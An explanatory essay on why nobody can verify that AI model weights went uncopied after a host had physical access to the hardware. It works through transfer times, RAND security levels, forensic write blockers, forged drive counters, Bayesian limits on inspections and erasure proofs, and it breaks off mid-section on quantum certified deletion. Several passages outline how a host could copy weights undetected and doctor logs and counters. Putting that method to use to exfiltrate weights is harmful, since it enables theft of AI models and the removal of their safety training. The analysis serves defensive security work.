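# Why the absence of copies of model weights cannot be verified after physical access

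## What is to be verified, and who controls the evidence

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A computer stores them as ordinary files, and anyone who can read a file can copy it without changing the original. A company that runs its model on machines in somebody else's building may later want assurance that nobody there copied the weights. Once other people have had physical access to the hardware, no known inspection can give that assurance, because copying need not leave a trace and whoever had the machines usually kept the records too.

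A stolen copy is valuable because it spares the thief nearly all the work of building the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) points out that rebuilding a model takes the computing power, data and algorithms that went into the original. Running stolen weights takes only enough computing power to operate the model and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

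### The weights as a file

The French company Mistral AI, for example, put the weights of its Large 4 model online on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers it learned in training. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes, which matches the size of just over one terabyte that Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives for the official version. The whole model fits on a single two-terabyte drive.

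The time needed to send it over a network is also easy to work out:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ link speed in bits per second

Large 4 is 8.4 trillion bits, so a 10 gigabit-per-second link could transfer it in 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, if nothing else were using the link and the drives at both ends kept up. A 1 gigabit-per-second link would need two hours and 20 minutes.

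A thief can also shrink the file first. The standard method is quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. The 4-bit version of Large 4 is about 610 gigabytes and takes about eight minutes to transfer over the same link. NVIDIA cut one of its models, with 550 billion parameters, from 1,121 to 352.3 gigabytes and reported that accuracy held up on nearly every benchmark. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, mentions a more heavily compressed version of 233 gigabytes, though there is no public measurement of what the model loses. Compression also makes a copy harder to recognise, because the compressed file consists of different bytes and an inspector who searches a drive for an exact match with the original will miss it.

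The developers of the leading closed models do not disclose their models' sizes. RAND could say only that frontier weights reach terabytes, and for GPT-4 it relied on an outside estimate. Open models give some sense of the range. The largest model compared in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* is Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would take about 37 minutes to copy over the 10 gigabit link. A model ten times the size of Large 4 would take two hours and 20 minutes. The undisclosed sizes affect how long a thief would need, but weights of any plausible size would still fit on a few drives.

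RAND argues that large files make theft easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right when the thief has to transfer the file over a network the owner is monitoring. File size offers much less protection when the thief can unplug a drive and take it.

In a working data center the weights also sit in several places at once. The file is kept on storage drives. When a server starts the model, it reads the file, normally through its own main memory, into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. All of the parameters have to be loaded there because, although Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of them for any one fragment of text, the selection changes from fragment to fragment. Mistral says that the one-byte version of its earlier 675-billion-parameter model runs on one server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators. According to Lautier, the 4-bit Large 4 needs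 four of the newer B200 or B300 chips. Each such group of chips holds a complete set of weights, so a site that answers customers from 500 groups has 500 working copies, in addition to the stored file and its backups.

Some copies are kept outside the data center. Thiergart noted that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although she expected this to become less common. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate route of attack and asks companies to consolidate their copies on a small number of monitored systems.

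Encryption protects the weights in some of these places. A drive full of encrypted weights is useless to a thief who lacks the key. But an ordinary accelerator computes with unencrypted weights, so they have to exist in readable form somewhere in the machine while the model runs. Confidential computing aims to protect them during that time, using hardware features meant to keep data secret even from whoever operates the machine. RAND's experts strongly favoured it, but RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

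### Owner, host and inspector

The *owner* is the company that owns the weights. The *host* is the company or state that controls the building and the machines where the weights run. The *inspector* checks the host's conduct for the owner or the owner's government. When an AI company runs its model in its own data center, it is both owner and host, which removes much of the problem. The full problem arises when the owner and host are different and the owner cannot rely on the host's assurances, as with plans to run frontier models abroad.

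"Physical access" means being able to touch, open, connect to, remove or replace the machines. Levels of access differ in what a person can do and in who keeps the evidence afterwards.

A repair technician or delivery driver spends only minutes or hours near the machines. Such a visitor need not carry anything out. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give its user full remote control of a device, so a visitor could leave one behind and collect the data later. But a visitor does not control the door log or the cameras. If those records are accurate and complete, an investigator can at least say who was in the room and for how long.

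Staff who replace failed drives, reinstall software and move data between servers have a chance to copy the weights each time. Because these tasks are part of the job, a log entry for the theft may look just like one for a repair. The experts whom RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The attack routes RAND lists include bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired.

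**Full possession** is the normal position of a host. It employs the guards, runs the network and stores the camera footage. It can take a server out of service, open it, attach instruments and put it back. It can practise on an identical machine first and take as long as it needs. The host made, and could have altered, nearly every record an investigator would ask for.

In a **seizure**, a government or an armed group takes the machines and shuts the owner out. RAND lists armed break-in and military takeover as routes of attack. Cutting the power normally clears the accelerators' memory, but the drives keep their contents, and the new holder may leave the machines running. Seizure is the most drastic grade of access, but it leaves the owner in less doubt than full possession, in which a host can secretly copy the weights and go on honouring the contract for years. After a seizure, the owner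 knows that custody (unbroken control or observation of the machines by the owner or someone the owner trusts) has ended, and can plan on the assumption that the weights have been taken.

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that steals in secret. This matters for hosting, because RAND expects companies to have a significantly harder time than its analysis implies where the local intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil.

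### Three different claims

When a host says that the weights are "gone" or "safe", it could mean any of these:

1. This machine no longer holds the weights (the *erasure claim*).
2. Nobody copied the weights while they were here (the *non-copying claim*).
3. No copy exists anywhere outside the owner's control (the *absence claim*).

The erasure claim is about the present state of a machine that an inspector can physically examine. To support it, the inspector needs a complete list of the places in the machine that can store data, including the small memories in controllers and network cards, and a way to show that new data has replaced whatever each of them held. Shredding the whole machine would also work. In either case, the inspector has to know that the parts are original, because destroying the data on a replacement drive doesn't show what happened to the data on the drive it replaced.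 Even the easiest claim therefore depends on an inventory that someone other than the host has kept.

The claim that the weights were not copied is about the past, so inspecting the machine today cannot verify it. Verification needs an unbroken record, for the whole period, of every route by which the data could have left, covering the network, the ports, removed drives, backups and the people with access to the chips. A gap of 14 minutes is long enough to copy Large 4, and a compressed version takes less time. The record must also come from someone with no reason to falsify it, which rules out a party with full possession of the machine, even though that party is best placed to keep the record.

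The absence claim is about the rest of the world. No search can confirm it, because nobody can search every drive on Earth, but finding a single copy would refute it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The owner could argue for the absence claim only indirectly, by establishing the non-copying claim for every place the weights have ever been, starting with its own offices and its researchers' laptops, and then accounting for each machine that still holds them.

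One of these claims can be true while another is false. A host can copy a machine's contents and then wipe it in front of witnesses the next day. A spotless record at one site is compatible with a leak at another. The absence claim can even be true after somebody has made a copy, if that person later destroyed it. The owner cares about absence, but a host can most readily demonstrate erasure, and a certificate of erasure can easily be mistaken for proof of absence.

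### Preventing, detecting and verifying

Security measures have different aims, and achieving one does not achieve the others. Prevention makes the weights difficult to copy, and detection raises an alarm when somebody copies them. Verification establishes afterwards, to the satisfaction of someone who does not trust the host, that nobody copied them.

If hardware capped all network traffic leaving a building at about 266 kilobits per second, sending the 1.05 terabytes of Large 4 would take a year. Such a cap is useful prevention, although RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether these limits work and how much they burden legitimate users. However, it would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. An owner also could not cite the cap years later as proof that nothing left without showing that it had been in place and unaltered throughout.

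Detection has a similar gap. The absence of an alarm is strong evidence against an intrusion only if an intrusion would probably have triggered one. That probability may be low for the strongest attackers. According to RAND, most advanced intruders persist for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

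RAND's 2024 report remains the common reference for preventing weight theft. Its team interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors (ways to reach and remove the weights) in nine categories. Seven of the 38 involve unauthorized physical access. The team rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight were likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the top two. The team used these ratings to define five security levels, each based on the attacker that a system should withstand.

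| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some measures that bear on physical access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights kept in cloud providers' data centers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guards; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | No devices near the weights; hardware limits on output |
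| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; routine device inspections |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest of its security levels. Its experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever be much of an obstacle to the strongest states.

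By May 2025 Thiergart was co-leading a task force of around 40 people from across the industry, which aimed to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. She informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, with 44 attack vectors and five parallel levels. They consider weights easier to protect because a company can centralize them on secured servers, whereas know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. They also note that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

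Very little of this addresses verification by a distrustful outsider. SL3 calls for frequent checks for signs of compromise, but the company runs those checks on its own systems. RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to carry out themselves, even though the settings it aims to protect include "on-premises deployment", where a separate organization runs the model. In a host's building, the host controls many of these measures. It keeps the visitor log required at SL2, and it employs the people who supervise everyone's access at SL5, unless the owner stations its own people at the site.

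## Why copying leaves no trace and a later inspection cannot rule it out

Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inspector who distrusts the host's logs and guards and examines the machines instead will find nothing missing. Stealing a gold bar, by contrast, leaves one fewer bar in the vault, which a count would reveal.

### The physics of a copy

Physicists came to this question by asking how much energy a computer has to turn into heat. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) explains that the answer depends on whether an operation is logically reversible, meaning that each end state could have come from only one starting state. Erasing an unknown bit is not reversible, because 0 and 1 both end up as 0 and nobody can tell afterwards which it was. Each such erasure must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature,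 or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This rule is called Landauer's principle.

Copying a bit onto a blank medium, by contrast, has no minimum heat output, because different starting states lead to different end states. If the blank starts at 0, the pair (original, blank) stays (0, 0) when the original is 0 and changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) when the original is 1.

Bennett described a device that would copy this way, using three tiny magnets that each store a bit by pointing in one of two directions. The first magnet is fixed at 0 for reference. The second is fixed and holds the data. The third can move, and it starts at 0 next to the reference magnet. The device slowly moves this third magnet into a sideways field just strong enough that the magnet no longer settles in either direction. As the magnet leaves the field close to the data magnet, the data magnet's weak pull tips it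 into the matching direction. The data magnet itself doesn't change. The slower the movement, the less heat the device gives off, with no lower limit. Running the device backwards would return the copy to 0 with equally little heat, so in principle somebody could make a copy, use it and then undo it without leaving a lasting physical record.

*Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2003) describes as widely accepted the rule that a suitable physical process can in principle carry out any logically reversible operation without a net increase in entropy. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton had challenged this view. *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bub, 2002) replied that they were mistaken and that information can in principle be acquired, but not destroyed, without increasing entropy. The dispute matters little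 to an inspector because the heat involved is so small. Suppose a thief copied the 8.4 trillion bits of Mistral's Large 4 onto a drive full of unknown data, releasing the full heat that Landauer's principle assigns to each bit. The total would be about 25 billionths of a joule, which a 100-watt bulb uses in a quarter of a nanosecond. The heat would also appear at the thief's drive and leave no mark on the original.

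Real computers are nowhere near these limits, and Bennett stressed how much more energy they waste. So the physics does not show that copying in an actual data center has no side effects. It shows that no law of nature guarantees a lasting one. Whatever traces there are come from the way engineers built the equipment, and whoever controls the equipment can work on them. (Quantum states behave differently, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown one, but model weights are ordinary classical bits.)

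### Forensic imaging

Police examiners routinely copy drives without changing them. Because a defendant could challenge altered evidence, the examiner copies the seized drive through a *write blocker* and then works on the copy. A write blocker is a device that passes on commands to read the drive and stops commands that would change it.

The National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2008) covers one such product, the Tableau T8. A tester in a US government laboratory sent 66 different commands through the T8 to a 40-gigabyte drive, while instruments recorded what entered and left the device. Seven of the commands reached the drive. The laboratory also tried to create and delete files with ordinary operating system commands and ran a widely used imaging program. In every test, the T8 blocked anything that would have changed user or operating system data,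 and it always allowed reading.

A thief can use the same equipment. Portland State University's course page *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media* lists write blockers for NVMe drives, the fast solid-state drives common in servers. A member of the host's staff could remove a drive, copy it through a write blocker and put it back. The files and their timestamps would be unchanged, because updating a timestamp requires a write and the blocker stops writes.

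Write blockers sometimes fail. The US standards agency NIST (2012) described tests of three blockers from leading manufacturers. With one of them, a single sector of the test drives kept changing. A less common write command got through over a USB connection and altered the drive, a fault the manufacturer has since fixed. A thief could leave a mark this way, but a careful one would buy an identical drive, test the blocker on it first and compare the contents before and after.

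Solid-state drives also reorganize their storage on their own, in a background process called garbage collection. A write blocker does not prevent this, because garbage collection needs no command from outside the drive. If an inspector finds that data has moved within a drive, that shows only that the drive had power.

### Traces that real machines leave

The T8 tests examined the data on the drive, but not the counters that a drive keeps about itself, such as its hours of operation. Copying might also leave traces in a server's other records, its chips' power draw, or the wear on its parts. A handout from NIST (2022) quotes the agency's draft review of digital forensics, which said that every interaction with a digital device "has the potential to leave a trail". However, *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), the final version of that review, cautioned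 that examiners may not discover all the evidence, according to the forensic research center CSAFE.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Grier (2011), a security consultant who found signs of copying where other experts had thought there were none. In *Detecting Data Theft Using Stochastic Forensics*, he accepted that copying a file creates no known artifact of its own, but noticed that copying a large folder produces an unusual pattern of access times. In ordinary use, many folders go untouched for months, whereas a bulk copy goes through every subfolder in one run. Access times only move forward unless someone tampers with them, so after a bulk copy no subfolder can show a last access earlier than the copy. Many rarely used subfolders will show the date of the copy.

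Grier turned the pattern into a score. For a suspected date, an examiner takes all the subfolders that already existed then. If any of them has a last access before that date, the score is 0. Otherwise:

score = subfolders last accessed at the suspected time ÷ all subfolders that existed before it

Grier first tried the idea in a simulation with two folders of 1,000 items each, about 100 accesses a day, and a copy of one folder on day 200. The cluster was still plain on day 300. In a real investigation, a folder with about 6,000 subfolders scored above 0.3 for a date around 50 days earlier, which supported the client's suspicion. A second folder, which somebody had copied with permission, scored above 0.9 for a date about 70 days earlier. The three remaining folders scored 0 for every date in the previous 180 days. Grier concluded that the absence of a cluster is strong evidence that nobody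 copied the folder.

This is a counterexample to the claim that an inspection can never reveal anything about past copying, but it depends on conditions that a hosted model mostly lacks. The pattern needs thousands of rarely opened folders, whereas a model's weights are usually a modest number of large files that servers read every time they start. Grier also excluded deliberate tampering and changes to the system clock. On Unix-type systems such as Linux, a program copies a file by reading it in the ordinary way, so the file system does not distinguish copying from other reads. Some systems do not update access times, and imaging the whole drive through a write blocker leaves them unchanged.

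Even in an office, virus scans and recursive directory listings resemble copying because they also go through every folder. Patel and Singh (2013), in *Detection of data theft using fuzzy inference system*, objected that methods of this kind produce many false positives because copying looks so much like a file search. Grier had not yet run a blinded trial to measure the error rate. The public collections of test data had no record of which files had been copied or when.

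Normal use of a model looks like copying because both read the weights from memory. Large 4 uses about 52 billion parameters per fragment of text. At one byte per parameter, producing 20 fragments (about a sentence) one after another for a single user requires reading roughly 1.04 terabytes of weights from the accelerators' memory, almost exactly as much as reading the whole model once. Chips that serve many users at once share some of these reads, but they still read weights all day. A meter that counts memory reads, or measures the power they consume, would have to distinguish one extra pass from an enormous number of ordinary ones.

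Moving the weights *out* of the accelerators is less common, and a trusted instrument on the right cable could detect it. A thief can avoid that cable by copying from storage, where reads of the complete file are routine. If 500 groups of chips each fetch the file from a central store during a software update, one more fetch raises the total by 0.2%. An inspector also reads the whole file when computing a checksum to confirm that it is intact. Wear on the storage is no better evidence of copying, because flash memory wears out mainly through writing and erasing.

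Copying does leave new data on the receiving drive, and it may leave a record on the network between the two machines. Grier noted that investigators already had methods for detecting copying when they could examine the drive or the network. But a host that has made a secret copy will not hand over the drive that contains it.

### Records the host can change

Even if a drive kept an exact count of everything read from it, and the total from legitimate use were predictable, an inspector would still need some assurance that the count was genuine. A recent fraud in the hard drive market illustrates how hard that assurance can be to get.

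In January 2025, gHacks' *How to verify Seagate hard drives running hours after used-sold-as-new scandal* reported that at least fifty readers of the German technology publisher Heise had bought used Seagate drives as new. Some of the drives had run for tens of thousands of hours, but their standard self-monitoring data, called SMART, did not show this. Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* reported that Seagate had confirmed to the publisher that SMART values can be reset. A second log inside the drives, called FARM, still held the real operating hours and exposed the fraud.

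Heise's *Hard disk fraud* reported that almost 200 readers had found long running times on their new drives. It said the fraudsters could not reset the FARM values, but added "(yet?)". Heise's later *Even more sophisticated* reported that they had apparently learned to do so, starting with 20-terabyte drives. They had already been manipulating serial numbers.

The case concerns hours of operation rather than reads, and the forgeries were imperfect, since some buyers noticed physical wear. Still, the forgers were trying to sell second-hand drives at a higher price. They altered the first record, and after buyers began checking the second, somebody altered that too. A state that wants a frontier model has a stronger motive and can hire better engineers. It also has an easier option than editing a counter, which is to copy the weights from one drive and show the inspector another that holds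 the same file and has an unremarkable history. To catch the substitution, the inspector needs an earlier record of which drive belongs in the machine and some feature of the drive that the host cannot reproduce.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Probability theory makes it possible to state how much an inspection should change anyone's mind. Let E stand for everything the inspector observes. Bayes' rule then gives:

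odds of a copy after seeing E = odds before × (probability of E if there is a copy ÷ probability of E if there is none)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the inspector finds the weights on an unauthorized laptop, the ratio is very large, because this would almost never happen with an honest host. If E is equally probable whether or not the host copied the weights, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

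A host with full possession can aim for a ratio of 1, where every possible observation is exactly as probable with a copy as without one. It runs the site without copying anything on most days, so it knows what the evidence should look like. It can copy from a backup through a write blocker, log the job as a drive replacement and correct any counter that looks out of line. If it fully succeeds, better analysis cannot help the inspector. Any rule for accusing a host depends on observations, so a rule that accuses 30% of the hosts that copied will also accuse 30% of those that did not.

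A weaker form of the result holds even if the host's imitation is imperfect. The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one group of outcomes. Here, the two sets are the probabilities of what the inspector would find with a guilty host and with an innocent one. The inspector's rate of correct accusations can exceed the rate of false ones by at most this distance. If the host reduces it to 0.05, an inspector who never accuses an innocent host has at most a 5% chance of catching a guilty one.

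For an inspection without false alarms, two numbers determine what a clean result means. One is the prior p, the probability of a copy that the inspector assumed beforehand. The other is the detection probability d, the chance that the inspection would reveal a copy if there was one. A clean result can come about in two ways. There was a copy and the inspection missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there was no copy, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pd, so:

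probability of a copy after a clean inspection = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If 200 of 1,000 hosts have made a copy, p is 0.2. An inspection with d = 0.3 catches 60 of them. The other 140 pass, along with the 800 hosts without one, so the probability that a host that passed has a copy is 140 ÷ 940, or about 0.15. With d = 0, all 1,000 pass and the probability is still 0.2.

| Detection probability d | Probability of a copy after a clean result, if p = 0.2 | Same, if p = 0.5 |
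|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

If an owner starts with a 20% probability that the weights were copied, an inspection that finds nothing lowers it to 1% only if it would catch about 96% of copies. If the inspection also raises false alarms at a rate f, the probability of a copy after a clean result is p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)], where p is the starting probability and d is the share of copies the inspection catches. When d equals f, the result is p, as with the perfect imitator.

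The formula does not determine p, which is a judgement about the host's motives and opportunities. Two people who start at 0.05 and 0.5 will still be that far apart after an inspection with d = 0, however thorough it looked. Such an inspection might deter a host from copying, but only if the host wrongly believes that it could get caught.

Repeating a weak inspection reliably makes up for its weakness only if a copy missed once has a fresh chance of being found the next time. If each inspection had an independent 30% chance of finding a copy, ten of them would have a combined chance of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and ten clean results would lower p from 0.2 to about 0.007. The assumption of independence may hold when inspectors visit a random selection of sites, since the next selection can include a site they missed.

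It is not fair when the inspection has a blind spot. Suppose that 30% of copying hosts use a method the inspection always detects, while 70% use one it never detects. The first inspection has the same overall d of 0.3, and a clean result again leaves a probability of 0.15. The second inspection adds nothing, because any copy that survived the first was made by a method that the inspection cannot see. The probability is still 0.15 after a thousand visits. More generally, if a share b of copying hosts is in the blind spot, no number of clean inspections can push the probability below:

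pb ÷ (1 − p(1 − b))

The host also chooses how to copy the weights. If it knows or can guess what the inspectors check, it will pick a method they don't check, so b moves towards 1 and the floor rises back towards p. Adding a different kind of inspection helps if it can detect some of the methods the first one misses, but sending a larger team to examine the same counters doesn't help.

### Proving a negative

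Some negatives can be proved, although people often summarize this problem by saying that none can. A mathematician can prove that there is no largest prime number. Anyone can look in a kitchen and establish that it contains no elephant, because the kitchen is small, an elephant is hard to overlook, and nobody is moving one between rooms during the search.

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true. If an observation would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking for it and failing to find it must make the hypothesis less probable, at least slightly. Read charitably, the saying means that absence of evidence is typically not *much* evidence of absence.

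His main example is the fossil record. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species supports the view that they share an ancestor. Not finding one counts against it, but usually by very little, because few animals become fossils and people have found only a small fraction of those that did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intermediate certainly existed if the species share an ancestor and had a 50% chance of existing if they don't. Suppose also that if it existed, the chance of anyone finding a fossil of it is 1%. Finding the fossil is then twice as probable with common ancestry as without it (0.01 against 0.005). Finding nothing has a probability of 0.99 with common ancestry and 0.995 without it, a likelihood ratio of about 0.995.

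The same reasoning applies to a clean inspection. If there are no false alarms, its likelihood ratio is 1 − d, so a clean result is some evidence against a copy whenever d is above zero, and the evidence is stronger when d is larger. Sober also discussed the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net with wide holes. If the net cannot hold fish shorter than ten inches, catching only longer fish is no evidence that the lake has no short ones. Likewise, a clean result is no evidence against a copy if the host can fully anticipate the inspection.

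The saying can also sensibly be read as a point about where the probabilities come from. An airport can measure how often its scanners find a test weapon, so a clean scan comes with a known error rate. Nobody has published a comparable rate for searches of data-center hardware after a capable state has had sole access to it, and the test data whose absence held up Grier would be even harder to produce here. An inspector can estimate d, but the estimate is mostly an opinion about how good the adversary is.

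A negative can be proved when somebody can list all the places to look and search them reliably. An inspector can read every sector of a drive and establish that it contains only zeros. But the inspector cannot establish that a drive full of encrypted data contains no weights unless the host hands over the keys, because well-encrypted weights look like random numbers. Proving that no copy of the weights exists anywhere would also require a complete list of places to look, which the inspector doesn't have. The host decides which rooms and drives to declare, and a drive in somebody's coat pocket would not be among them.

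The claim that no one copied the weights is easier to verify than it might seem, because it concerns one building over a limited period, with a finite number of routes out. In principle, someone could monitor every route, but only while the weights are there, which is the argument for continuous monitoring.

### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that the host controls all the evidence, and it is weaker where the host does not. If the suspect is a visiting technician, who cannot rewrite the host's records, d may be substantial and an investigation may be worthwhile. A host may also overlook evidence, such as a log held by a network company or an instrument it didn't know about. An employee of the host might describe the copying, or the weights might turn up for sale.

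This last kind of evidence is much better for showing that a copy exists than for showing that none does. A credible defector can settle the question immediately. If no defector comes forward, that is like another inspection that finds nothing. Its chance d of revealing an existing copy is unknown, and probably low if RAND's experts are right about how few top-tier state attacks become public. If one copy in ten eventually came to light, years without a defector would lower a prior probability of 0.2 that a copy exists to only about 0.18.

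The argument also assumes that the host can at some point get the weights in usable form. If the host only handles encrypted weights and never obtains the key, copying the file doesn't give it a usable model, so the owner doesn't need to know whether it made copies. Confidential computing aims for this, but it works only if the chip can keep the decrypted weights and the key from someone who owns the building and has unlimited time with the hardware. The protection also has to last, because the host can store the encrypted file for years and wait for a flaw. If the key does get out, the theft is even harder to notice, because the thief only has to take the key, which is commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long.

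## What cryptography can and cannot prove about deletion

An inspector who cannot rely on the host's records could instead ask for a test that a machine can pass only if it no longer holds the weights. Cryptographers have designed such tests for ordinary computers, and these tests work for a single isolated machine with a known amount of memory. But no test on ordinary data can rule out a second copy elsewhere. Storing data in quantum states allows a stronger kind of proof, but only if the holder has not yet been able to read the data.

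### Filling the memory

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to clean cheap devices such as wireless sensors, which may carry malicious software and have no special security hardware. Their *proof of secure erasure* works by leaving no room for the old data:

1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and sends them.
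2. The device writes them over everything it holds.
3. The device sends them back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Random data don't compress, so the device needs its whole memory to hold them. Suppose a dishonest device with n bits of memory keeps b bits of old data. The other n − b bits can take only 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ different states, but the verifier chose from 2ⁿ possible strings, so the device can give the right answer for at most one string in 2ᵇ. Keeping 100 bits (about 13 bytes) leaves it less than one chance in 10³⁰ of passing, however fast it can compute.

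The drawback is transfer time. For a server with 32 terabytes of storage, the first step takes about 43 minutes at 100 gigabits per second (8 × 32 trillion ÷ 100 billion = 2,560 seconds), if the drives can write that fast. Sending everything back takes about another 43 minutes.

Perito and Tsudik therefore looked for a shorter reply. They used a *message authentication code*, a checksum that depends on a key, and took the key from the last bits of the random data. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to store everything that came before. With an ordinary checksum, it could do the calculation as the data arrive and discard each piece. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, receiving the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest of three codes took another 28. The shorter reply makes the proof slightly less certain, because it relies on nobody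 having broken the code.

The verifier can save more time by checking only some blocks, chosen at random after the device has filled its memory. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, then t checks reveal this with a probability of about:

1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

If a sensor is missing about 1% of its blocks, 512 checks have a 99.4% chance of detecting it. (Perito and Tsudik print 99.94%, apparently a slip.) The size of model weights makes a hidden copy easier to detect. A server that secretly kept the 610-gigabyte version of Mistral's Large 4 in its 32 terabytes would be missing about 1.9% of the random data, and 512 checks would catch it 99.995% of the time.

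### What the proof assumes

The verifier has to know how much memory the device has. Perito and Tsudik assumed an attacker who can change the software but not the hardware, and they said that software checks of this kind cannot work against modified hardware. A host with full possession of a server can modify its hardware too. If the verifier believes the server has 32 terabytes of storage but it really has 34, the host can keep the weights in the extra two and the server will still pass the test.

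Even in an unmodified machine, some memory is hard to fill. The device needs a program to receive and return the data, and Perito and Tsudik kept this program in about 11 kilobytes of read-only memory. A server has many more such places, including in its accelerators and network cards. Solid-state drives also contain spare storage that ordinary write commands cannot address directly. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proof-of-secure-erasure protocols from data erasure tools, which aim to make old data unrecoverable even with advanced forensic techniques. A proof of secure erasure shows only that the device filled its memory with random data.

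The device must also work alone, because another machine could store the random data and supply the answers while the device keeps its old contents. Perito and Tsudik assumed that the device communicates only with the verifier, and suggested jamming its radio to enforce this. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objected that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. Trujillo-Rasua also proved, under standard assumptions, that no protocol is secure if a helper machine may be right next to the verifier. A secure protocol exists if the helper must stay beyond some minimum distance, however small.

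That protocol works by timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within t seconds must come from a distance of at most ct ÷ 2, where c is the speed of light. Bursuc and colleagues developed three protocols on this principle and proved them secure even if the distant helper has unlimited memory and computing power. In the simplest, the verifier fills the device with random data, then asks for one random block at a time and rejects late answers. Another avoids the long transfer by sending a short seed, from which the device computes the data to store. The calculation is designed so that a device missing part of the data cannot recompute it in time.

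These protocols are meant for small devices, and timing the replies would be much weaker evidence in a data center. A drive may take 100 microseconds to find a block, which is long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back, so a prompt reply does not rule out help from a machine in the next building. The inspector would have to disconnect the server from everything else and search it for hidden links, which again requires physical control of the machine.

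A proof of erasure does not cover copies that left the machine before the test, so even a flawless proof supports only the claim that this machine no longer holds the weights.

### Why ordinary data cannot have a deletion certificate

An owner would prefer a stronger guarantee called *certified deletion*. The owner gives someone encrypted data and later asks for a certificate of deletion. If the certificate is valid, the holder can never recover the data, even if the key leaks afterwards.

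Broadbent and Islam (2019) wrote in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* that proving deletion is clearly "impossible using classical information alone", where "classical" means non-quantum. In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (September 2026), Kalai and Raizes also write that nobody can enforce erasure, because a malicious server "can always undetectably copy the ciphertext", meaning the encrypted data.

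Whatever deletion certificate the owner requests, an honest holder must be able to compute it from the ciphertext and the owner's messages. A dishonest holder can therefore copy the ciphertext, compute the same certificate from one copy and keep the other. The owner receives the same messages in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the certificate is no evidence about the second copy. As Kundu and Tan (2022) say in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion*, the certificate can only convince the owner that the holder deleted one copy. Better encryption doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the encryption works. Proofs of secure erasure avoid this problem only by assuming that the holder has nowhere to store a second copy.

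Broadbent and Islam explain proof of deletion by comparing it to returning a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key has given up its contents, because there was only one safe. Returning a file gives no such assurance, because files can be copied. An unknown quantum state is more like the safe, because nobody can copy it perfectly.

### How a quantum certificate works

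A *qubit* is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Whoever prepares one can encode a value in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the same basis returns the value and leaves the qubit unchanged. Measuring it in the other basis returns a random result and destroys the value.

Broadbent and Islam built an encryption scheme on this, which Bartusek and Khurana simplified in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022). To encrypt one secret bit, the owner prepares a row of qubits, each with a random value in one of two bases, chosen at random. The qubits in the first basis form a mask that hides the secret, and those in the second are checks. The holder doesn't know which are which.

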